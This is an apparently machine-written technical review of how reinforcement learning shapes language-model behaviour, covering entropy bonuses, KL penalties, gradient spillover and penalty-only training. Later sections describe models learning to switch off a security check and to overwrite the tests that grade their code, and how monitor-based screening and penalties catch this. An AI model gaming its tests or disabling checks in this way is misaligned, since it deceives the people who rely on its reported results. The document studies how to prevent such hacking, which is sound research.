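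Published experiments show that training can be sensitive to the weight of the entropy bonus. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exploded by step 40 at a weight of 0.005, but not at 0.001. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports a policy that became almost uniform at a weight of 0.05.

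Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRE* why an entropy bonus harms long answers most. If the bonus moves 0.1% of the probability at each step to tokens that make no sense, about 60% of 512-token answers contain none of them, but fewer than 2% of 4,096-token answers do. In their tests on competition mathematics, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when answers were limited to 512 tokens. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every weight they tried reduced accuracy.

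Some methods restrict the bonus to tokens that the model already considers plausible. This stops the bonus from promoting nonsense, but it would still bring the probabilities of beginning a refusal and beginning harmful instructions closer together if both were plausible. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) combines a similar restriction with a bonus weight that adjusts during training. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) also adapts the weight, and notes that researchers still disagree about whether the bonus is necessary. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds strong results both with and without it.

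Developers are also divided on whether to use KL penalties. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, and Kimi among those trained with it for stability. Without the penalty, an update on tied rewards does not pull the policy back towards the reference model.

Developers who keep the KL penalty often give it a tiny weight. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and then zero. This schedule improved the accuracy of a small Gemma model by about 2% compared with training without a KL penalty, and entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of to 0.10. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a weight of 0.005 on models rewarded for signals such as their own certainty. The penalty delayed their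 collapse into shorter, overconfident answers but did not prevent it.

At a KL weight of 0.005, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the exact formula multiplies its odds over the other by e²⁰⁰. The reference model then has almost no influence on their final odds. If two responses get the same reward, the reference model alone determines their final odds, although a penalty with so small a weight may act too slowly to bring the policy to those odds within a training run.

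## Theory for neural networks: habits spread over many responses and contexts

The formulas so far treat the harmful instructions as one response with its own logit. A real model can word those instructions in thousands of ways and give them in reply to thousands of prompts. All of these responses depend on the same weights. Removing the tendency to give harmful instructions means lowering the probability of all of these responses, most of which training never samples.

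### The covariance rule

Let fᵢ be 1 if response i shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour's total probability is P = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ. Under the natural gradient, each response's probability changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − R), so

dP/dt = Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ(rᵢ − R) = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢrᵢ − P × R

The last expression is the average of the product of f and r minus the product of their averages, which is their covariance. The behaviour spreads if it tends to occur in responses with above-average rewards. The covariance also equals −P(1 − P)G, where G is the reward gap for the whole class. A class of responses therefore follows the same rule as a single response.

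This relationship is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) writes the equation as the sum of a selection term, which is the covariance between a trait and fitness, and a transmission term for changes in the trait between parent and offspring. The transmission term is zero here because whether a given response shows the behaviour doesn't depend on how often the model produces it.

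### A habit that grows without a reward of its own

Suppose a model repairs software and gets a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. In 20% of its answers, the model also switches off a security check. The reward does not directly depend on the security check, but answers that switch it off pass the tests 60% of the time, while other answers pass 40% of the time.

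| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the check | 12% | 8% |
| Leaves the check on | 32% | 48% |

The average reward is 0.44, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.032. The habit grows at that rate although nobody rewards it.

How far the habit grows depends on which parameters the responses share. If every response has its own logit, all the passing answers gain in proportion and all the failing ones shrink. The habit then levels off at 12/44, or about 27%, because eventually every answer passes and earns the same reward. If instead an early token determines whether the answer switches off the check, and training changes only this token's probability, the pass rates with and without the habit stay at 60% and 40%. The difference in average reward therefore persists, and the habit approaches 100%.

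A penalty for switching off the check makes the habit shrink at first only if it exceeds this 0.2 difference in pass rates. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every answer with the habit halves the habit's initial growth rate. With separate logits, even this penalty eventually removes the habit, because answers that pass with the check on then earn the most reward. If training changes only the early token, the habit still approaches 100%.

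The covariance rule also covers quantities that vary by degree. *No Free Lunch* (2025) uses it to predict that entropy falls in a natural-gradient step if the responses that are already likely have the higher advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between such predictions and real training. It suggests that this may be because the theory assumes a simple optimiser that differs from the one used in practice. The rule may be no better at predicting how other habits grow.

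### Contexts that training never samples

Under the ordinary gradient, with separate logits for each prompt, the logit of response i to prompt x changes by

d(x) × p(i|x) × (r(x, i) − R(x))

where d(x) is the share of training prompts that are x, and R(x) is the average reward on that prompt. If training never includes the prompt, d(x) is zero and so is the change, whether the harmful answer would have earned zero or a large penalty.

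Rare contexts are nearly as hard to reach. A run of 500 updates with 32 prompts each draws 16,000 prompts. If a context appears once in 100,000 prompts on average, the run has an 85% chance of never including it.

A neural network's behaviour in an unsampled context can still change, because updates from other prompts alter the weights that produce it. The reward that trainers would have given in that context does not affect the direction of the change.

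### Mixtures of conditional policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built models in which this indirect change is easy to predict. They describe a model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(y|x)

Here πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x, and wᵢ is that policy's weight. Each policy is conditional, so it can behave differently in different contexts. The weights come from a softmax over logits and are the same for every prompt. Training changes only these weights, according to each policy's average reward on the training prompts.

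Suppose one policy solves English programming tasks well and gives harmful instructions to people who write in French, while another solves fewer tasks and refuses harmful requests in both languages. Training on the English tasks favours the first policy, so harmful answers in French become more common.

The model also explains why the more common of two equally rewarded policies pulls further ahead. For a policy with logit zᵢ, let vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ). The ordinary gradient gives

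dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − R)/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the policies. For two policies with equal rewards, v changes by the same amount, so the difference between their values of v stays constant. If their weights start in the ratio 3:1, v might be 1 for the common policy and 3 for the rare one. By the time training has lowered these to 0.5 and 2.5, the ratio of the weights is 5:1. A harmful policy that ties with a safe one in training can therefore crowd it out if it starts ahead.

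In the Alice and Bob experiment, the questions labelled A and B were identical apart from the label. Only Bob answered the B questions, so when training on the A questions removed that policy, accuracy on B fell to zero. Four models gave the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on A, before and after | Accuracy on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
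| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

The models still answered the same questions under label A, so they had not forgotten how to answer them. The effect also occurred without artificial labels, in a run where the two contexts were different sets of exam questions. Accuracy on the untrained set again fell to zero, from 36.5%.

A larger version had 20 policies, one for each way of answering questions with three of the six labels and refusing the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. In the experiment with year labels, no policy answered questions from 2027, so accuracy on those questions stayed at zero through two rounds of training on earlier years.

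Barzdukas and colleagues also saw a habit grow that was not itself rewarded. They fine-tuned a model to answer B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and refuse them when it reasoned in English. On A questions, it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to B questions, whatever language the model reasoned in. At the start, the model reasoned in Chinese in 42% of its responses to B questions, and about 88% of those responses were correct, compared with at most 2% of the English ones. The covariance between Chinese reasoning and reward was therefore about 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. After training, the model reasoned in Chinese on 97% of B questions and 95% of A questions, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

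The experiments show that training can strengthen bad behaviour in contexts it never samples. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary models, since the researchers created the policies by fine-tuning and made most of them state their own names. The researchers found it difficult to make the set-up more realistic in several ways at once. They describe their mechanism as a clean special case of Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, which argues that training favours motivations that lead to behaviour that gets them selected.

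### How one update changes other responses

Most networks do not divide neatly into fixed policies. For small steps, the general rule for one prompt, which *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) uses in a study of AI agents, is

change in ln p(y) ≈ η × Σⱼ Aⱼ × ⟨g(y), g(yⱼ)⟩

The sum runs over the sampled responses yⱼ with their advantages Aⱼ. Moving the weights along the gradient g(y) makes response y more likely. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures the overlap between two gradients and is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Penalising one response therefore also makes other responses less likely if their gradients overlap with its own, whether or not those responses are harmful.

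*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits this influence into three parts, which are the push on the trained example's logits, the similarity between the trained example and the observed one, and the effect of softmax. The similarity depends on the network and need not match a person's judgement. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, training on images of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal, where safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests.

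### The squeezing effect

A penalty can make good responses less likely even without any overlap. Suppose the chat model answers the locked-door question with a vague reply 90% of the time, suggests a locksmith 9% of the time and gives harmful instructions 1% of the time. The algorithm penalises the harmful instructions once, with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1. By the single-sample formula, their logit falls by 0.99, the vague reply's logit rises by 0.90 and the locksmith suggestion's logit rises by only 0.09. The harmful instructions fall from 1% to about 0.2%, but the locksmith suggestion also falls, from 9% to 4.3%, while the vague reply rises to 95.6%.

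Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax model that penalising one response always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other response. The remaining responses tend to lose probability if they were already rare. This drop is largest when the penalised response was itself unlikely.

They studied the effect in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses and raises the odds of the chosen one. DPO usually uses text written by other models or people, so it can keep pushing down answers that the current model would almost never give. Policy-gradient training pushes down an answer only when the model samples it, which for a 1% answer is about once in 100 replies. This slows the squeezing but doesn't prevent it. If the harmful instructions earn −1 and the other answers earn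 0, the average update of the ordinary gradient lowers the locksmith suggestion from 9% to about 3.3% by the time the instructions fall to 0.1%. Under the natural gradient, both harmless answers would gain slightly.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of those prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrased versions of them, answers to other questions and random sentences. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely, even the chosen answers. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the chosen answers had risen in ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. This strengthening of whatever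 the model already favours may help explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat the same phrases.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer rare, so lowering their probability does less damage. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was. For dangerous content, this remedy would mean first teaching the model the harmful answers, which is hard to recommend if later training might fail to remove them.

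### Negative gradients in GRPO

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found related side effects when models learned from their own samples. They gave correct mathematics answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the wrong answers had a negative advantage only because the group average was subtracted from their reward.

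For each question, the researchers sampled eight answers, applied a single GRPO update and measured how much the probability of the correct answers changed. They restored the original weights before each new question. Some correct answers gained very little probability, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, many lost probability. When the researchers set the negative advantages to zero, the correct answers usually gained much more, and on many questions they gained several times as much.

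The worst cases were wrong answers that were almost right. One question asked for the number of odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly and described the right method, but left 29 out of a later list and arrived at eight instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the update also lowered the probability of the correct steps. Penalising a harmful answer that begins with a sound explanation of how locks work would likewise make the explanation less likely.

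Deng and colleagues derive a score for this damage from how similar the network's internal states and prediction errors are across correct and wrong answers. In a Qwen mathematics model, six of the ten questions with the highest scores were also among the ten where the correct answers gained least, compared with about two expected from a random ranking.

Their method, NTHR, uses a similar score to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalty most harms the correct answers, then reduces or removes that penalty. In five training runs with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's. The largest gain is less convincing than it looks, because it came entirely from a 12.5-point rise on one benchmark, while changes on the other four roughly cancelled out.

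A Qwen mathematics model trained only on its correct answers, with all negative gradients removed, averaged 39.8% on the same benchmarks, compared with 41.1% under ordinary GRPO. So a larger immediate gain for the sampled correct answers did not lead to better performance after full training.

Later studies agree that the damage depends on which answers the update pushes down. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools and finds that the most harmful negative gradients come from two kinds of wrong answers: those to which the model assigns low probability and those that resemble correct answers. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones but that still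 produce large gradients.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that an update can lower the probability of every answer in a group, including the correct ones. This happens when all the answers' gradients point in similar directions and the wrong answers' gradients are sufficiently larger than the correct answers'. The lost probability must go to answers outside the group, which nobody has scored.

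Two papers propose remedies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO and introduces a score that identifies harmful tokens before the update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser to avoid directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reports that this improves DPO on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

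### When spillover helps

The same overlap can weaken forms of a harmful behaviour that training never samples. Suppose an update lowers the log-probability of one set of lock-opening instructions by 0.5. If the gradient of a reworded version overlaps with the update half as much as the original's does, its log-probability falls by 0.25, which reduces its probability by about 22%. Screening loses this benefit because a dropped answer contributes no gradient, so it can't make similar answers less likely.

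Ren and Sutherland found that rephrased versions of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrased versions of the chosen ones, although the model had trained on neither. The push against particular answers had spread to others with similar content or wording.

Squeezing also helps when the most likely answer is good. If the locksmith suggestion starts at 90% and the vague reply at 9%, the same push against the harmful instructions raises the suggestion to 95.6%. A penalty is therefore safer once the model usually behaves well, but by then the model rarely samples the harmful answers the penalty is meant to remove.

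## Experiments that train on only the rewarded or only the penalised answers

In mathematics, a program can check each final answer, so researchers can choose which answers to include in an update. Several groups have trained a model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones.

Positive-only training has the same effect as giving correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0 with no baseline, so wrong answers become less likely only because correct ones become more likely. Negative-only training has the same effect as giving correct answers 0 and wrong answers −1 with no baseline, so any improvement has to come from the penalty.

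### The same average update with different noise

The two sets of rewards differ by a constant of 1, so in theory their average updates are identical. The individual updates are not. Suppose a model solves a problem by correct method A 50% of the time, by correct method B 20% of the time, and by a wrong method 30% of the time. With a step size of 1, a single sample changes these probabilities as follows:

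| Training | Sampled method | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | A | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Positive-only | B | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Positive-only | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Negative-only | A or B | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Negative-only | Wrong | 68% | 20% | 12% |

The average changes in the logits of A, B and the wrong method, weighted by how often each sample occurs, are +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21 under both kinds of training. But positive-only training also moves probability between the two correct methods, depending on which one the model samples. After two samples of A in a row, B's probability falls to 10%. Negative-only training doesn't change the probability of either correct method when the model samples one of them.

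Chung and colleagues call a low baseline committal and a high one non-committal. Positive-only training has a low baseline and negative-only training has a high one, so the theory predicts similar accuracy from both, but less variety after positive-only training.

### Zhu and colleagues' experiment

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model. The models wrote eight answers per problem, and a checker scored each answer +1 or −1. The researchers trained one version of each model on only the answers scored +1, another on only those scored −1, and others with PPO and GRPO, which use all the answers.

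For both one-sided versions, Zhu and colleagues switched off the software's default subtraction of the average reward. The answers in each version all have the same reward, so subtracting the average would have left zero and nothing to train on. They also used no KL penalty in these versions, whereas PPO and GRPO had one with a weight of 0.001, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

They measured performance with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt. A larger k gives more credit for variety. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a Pass@k of 50% for every k, while a model that solves each problem on 10% of attempts has a Pass@1 of 10% but a Pass@16 of 81%.

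To estimate Pass@k for a problem, the researchers sampled n answers, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. They then averaged over problems, with n at 256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 for Qwen3-4B.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Each cell shows Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass@256 in per cent.

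| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 88.4 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 17.9 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 78.9 / 100 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 / 84.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 18.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 77.5 / 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 / 90.1 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 24.1 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 83.2 / 100 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 89.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 22.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 80.9 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 88.4 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 24.0 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 80.0 / 97.5 |

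Positive-only training, which gave wrong answers zero reward, reduced them from 36.8% of attempts on MATH to 25.9%. With the penalty, they fell to 24.3%. Wrong answers became less common even at zero reward because correct answers received more, and the penalty added little to single-attempt accuracy.

The two kinds of training differed more at large k. Zhu and colleagues report that positive-only training falls below the base model beyond k = 8. The crossover ranges from k = 4 on MATH to k = 16 on AIME 2025, where the positive-only and base models then stay close until k = 256. Results on AIME 2025 and AMC23 are imprecise because the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single problem changes Pass@256 by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

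The loss of variety is clearest on MATH. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 3.1% of the problems. Negative-only training left that share unchanged, while positive-only training raised it to 8.8%. On some problems, wrong answers therefore became more common when training rewarded only correct ones.

Qwen3-4B can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which Zhu and colleagues turned off for both training and testing. Negative-only training reached 94.0% at Pass@1 and 98.0% at Pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. The original model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking on, so both methods appear to have recovered an ability the model already had.

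Positive-only training did not improve Qwen3-4B, and it substantially lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues conclude that positive-only training reinforces whatever behaviour currently dominates. Their loss function may also have contributed to the result, because it divides each answer's term by the answer's length. The two average updates are therefore no longer identical, and positive-only training gets an additional push towards shorter answers, which would work against long reasoning.

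### Where the probability goes

To explain the results, Zhu and colleagues calculated how one sampled token changes the logits. Their result equals the single-sample change that Li derives for REINFORCE, multiplied by the sampled token's probability. The extra factor appears because they differentiate the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The loss used in training divides the token's probability by its value at the time of sampling, which cancels the extra factor at the start of each update.

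Reinforcing a token in a correct answer lowers the logits of all other tokens, including tokens that would have led to a different correct solution. The model then samples the reinforced solution more often, and training reinforces it again. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the same cycle in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on MATH for 20 epochs. After the model's accuracy on other problems stopped improving, it kept getting more reliable on its training problems, and later updates only narrowed its range of correct solutions.

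A penalty moves probability towards answers that are already likely under the model, whether or not they are correct. In the example with methods A and B, almost all the probability that the wrong method loses goes to A, and B stays at about 20%.

Two features of negative-only training limit the damage to useful knowledge. When a token in a wrong solution has a probability close to 1, as an ordinary word might, its logit barely moves. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, that problem produces no further updates.

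The model's entropy on the test problems fits this account. It dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed near the base model's level under negative-only training. With PPO and GRPO, it was in between.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, extend the calculation to a group of answers. If C is the sum of the advantages in the group, the logit of an answer missing from the group changes by

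Δzᵢ = −η × C × pᵢ

where η is the step size and pᵢ is the answer's probability. GRPO makes C zero. Under positive-only training C is positive, so all missing answers lose logit, including the correct ones, and under negative-only training they all gain.

Yu and colleagues tested less extreme versions on the same model and dataset, again with eight answers per problem. Multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten made entropy collapse and lowered Pass@k at large k. Dividing them by ten improved on GRPO across the Pass@k range and matched the base model at k = 256, but could make training unstable. Raising entropy alone by the same amount made performance worse, so the benefit depended on which answers lost probability.

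Zhu and colleagues also recommend a compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct answers a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. This is equivalent to using rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting a baseline of about 0.91, and making the updates 10% larger. On MATH, it scored 76.6% at Pass@1 and 96.7% at Pass@256, combining most of the advantages of PPO and negative-only training.

### Results on other models

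Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, varied the starting model, training three models for 300 steps on a different mathematics dataset with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They compared the one-sided methods with DAPO, which learns from both rewarded and penalised answers.

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** improved under either one-sided method, but less than under DAPO. Negative-only training matched DAPO at Pass@32 and did not beat it.
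- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, got worse under either one-sided method and improved only when training used both kinds of answer.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base**, a general model without further training, failed in two different ways. Positive-only training taught it to guess the final answer without showing any reasoning. Negative-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

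Tang and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, report that entropy fell under positive-only training and stayed higher under negative-only training. The two groups disagree about how widely the accuracy gains apply.

Their results also go against the simple prediction that the two one-sided methods make equal updates on average. Both should then raise the average training reward, yet the reward of Qwen3-8B-Base dropped sharply at the start of positive-only training. Outdated samples may explain part of this. Tang and colleagues split each batch of answers into 16 successive updates, compared with four in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so most of Tang and colleagues' updates used answers from a slightly older policy. They also found that penalising wrong answers widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the generation software and those computed by the training software,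 a known cause of instability.

In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratio between the weights of correct and wrong answers mattered more than their absolute size. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on the validation problems. Weighted-REINFORCE favours penalties much more strongly, giving correct answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, and measured how often each base model could already solve a task within several attempts. Negative-only training helped mainly where the base model was already strong. On unfamiliar tasks it still kept entropy stable but improved accuracy little, while ordinary reinforcement learning continued to work. This fits the gradient analysis, since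 a penalty can make a correct answer more likely only if the model already gives that answer some probability.

### Negative-only training over long runs

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of negative-only updates, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE. A small reward for correct answers may be enough to keep training stable.

The danger is greatest on problems that the model always gets wrong. Positive-only training and GRPO skip such a problem, but negative-only training lowers the probability of all eight answers. These changes cancel on average, but each update still makes the answers the model has just written less likely, and the reward doesn't favour a sensible replacement. Over many updates, probability can drift to irrelevant tokens, which is how Tang and colleagues explain the garbled text.

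In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this drift. They study tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that fails a public test is faulty, but one that passes may fail later tests. In TACO, a collection of programming problems, 65% of the programs by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests were wrong. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many faulty ones.

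Their method, NOPO, penalises only the answers that fail and limits the penalty in two ways. The first limit multiplies the push against an answer by

2/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is 0.1. The multiplier is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and falls to about 0.09 when Δ is −30. An answer of several hundred tokens can reach that point if each token becomes only slightly less likely.

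The second limit multiplies the push by the share of answers in the group that passed. The push is a quarter of its full strength if 4 out of 16 passed, and zero if none did. NOPO therefore has no effect when every answer fails, which is the one situation where a plain penalty acts and GRPO does not. If a chat model gave harmful instructions in all 16 samples, NOPO would not penalise them.

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming, logic and mathematics. NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average Pass@16 over five benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 50.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE. On TACO, plain negative-only training reached 18.4%, compared with 13.6% for the base model, 15.9% for GRPO and 19.5% for NOPO. These evaluations reused the training problems, although the final scoring of programs included hidden tests. Training on TACO with either negative-only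 method also improved results on three other programming collections.

Pass@16 hides how common wrong answers remained. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on CodeContests, another programming collection:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

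NOPO made the model far more likely to find at least one correct program in 512 attempts, but it reduced the share of wrong programs only from 75% to 73%, while GRPO reduced it to 63%. Weighted-REINFORCE, which penalises failures ten times as strongly as it rewards passes, raised the share to almost 78%. In this experiment, relying more heavily on penalties made the model's attempts more varied but did not make failure much rarer.

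The experiment also doesn't show whether training stays stable over longer runs. Xu and colleagues stopped every run after at most 150 steps. When entropy began to grow out of control in a mainly penalty-based run, they evaluated the last version saved before that. Their scores therefore show what negative-only training can achieve if someone stops it in time.

### From wrong mathematics to harmful habits

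*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, uses Zhu and colleagues' result to argue that telling a model what to avoid is a better basis for alignment than telling it what people prefer. It argues that as training removes wrong answers, probability shifts to the remaining answers, a growing share of which are correct.

That argument depends on what the model would produce instead of the penalised answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems on a single attempt, so the probability taken from a mistake could often move to a correct solution. If a chat model's most likely alternative to one set of lock-picking instructions is a reworded set, penalising the first will initially make the second more likely. Wrong mathematical answers are also a mixture of unrelated mistakes, whereas a harmful habit can be a single behaviour that the model shows almost every time.

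The base models may also have seen some of the test material before. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 21% of them word for word, compared with 4% for the Llama model. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on these problems from 41% to 58%, and correct rewards raised it to 71%. Some of the gain in such experiments therefore does not depend on which answers the training rewards or penalises.

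Researchers disagree about the reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under meaningless rewards mainly to leaked test problems, because only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models. Wu and colleagues argue that familiarity with the type of task matters more, because random rewards also helped on some logic tasks with no sign of leakage. Under either explanation, Zhu and colleagues' results may depend substantially on what Qwen models had already learned.

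Accuracy is also an indirect measure of unlearning. Pass@1 gives the total share of wrong answers, which can fall while one particular mistake becomes more common. Pass@k at large k is even less informative about how often a behaviour occurs, because a problem counts as solved at k = 256 if one attempt is correct, even if the other 255 all repeat the same mistake.

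## Experiments that compare withholding reward with penalising a harmful behaviour

Some experiments try to control one behaviour rather than wrong answers in general. That behaviour is usually reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model that writes programs may overwrite the tests that check its code. Once a detector flags such an answer, trainers can exclude it from the update, set its reward to zero or subtract a penalty.

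Most of these experiments study how to prevent a behaviour. The behaviour is rare when reinforcement learning begins, and the trainers intervene from the first step. Far fewer experiments test how to remove a behaviour the model has already learned.

### Screening and penalties for a coding loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study a loophole of this kind. In the first version of their experiment, from December 2025, they trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The evaluation software called a function that ran the tests, and the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

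Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers exploited the loophole or attempted to. Training used GRPO for 200 steps with 256 answers per step, so such an answer would initially appear about once every four steps. The model still learned the hack within 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written. Another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. A model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

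The researchers then compared a penalty on flagged answers with screening, running each version three times. With perfect labels, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and rose slowly to 0.9% under screening. Both rates are far below 79%, so screening prevented most of the hacking without penalising it.

The small rise under screening surprised the researchers, because no successful hack had contributed to an update. They noticed that attempts to overwrite the tests had persisted and grown. An answer that overwrites the tests but also solves the problem does not count as a hack, so it stays in the update and earns full reward.

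In a made-up group of eight answers, two are correct and leave the tests alone, four are honest failures, one is correct but overwrites the tests, and one is a hack. Correct answers earn 1 and honest failures earn 0.

| Treatment of the hack | Average reward of answers that overwrite the tests | Average reward of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Dropped from the update | 1 | 0.33 |
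| Reward of 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Reward of −1 | 0 | 0.33 |

If the choice to overwrite the tests has its own logit, that logit rises whenever the overwriting answers have a higher average reward than the others. Dropping the hack from the group leaves the overwriting answers with an average of 1, so the logit still rises, but more slowly because fewer answers contribute to the update. Giving the hack zero reward also slows the rise without stopping it, because the correct answer among the overwriting ones keeps their average above the others' 0.33. In this group, overwriting becomes less common only if the hack's reward is below −0.33. Hacks and attempted hacks share much of their text, so an update on one is likely to affect the other.

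### The cost of an inaccurate detector

Because real detectors make mistakes, the researchers also tried labels with random errors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a second language model acting as a judge. Across all the detectors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalty run. Most runs either avoided hacking completely or ended at 40–60%. With so few failures, the difference between four and one could be partly due to chance.

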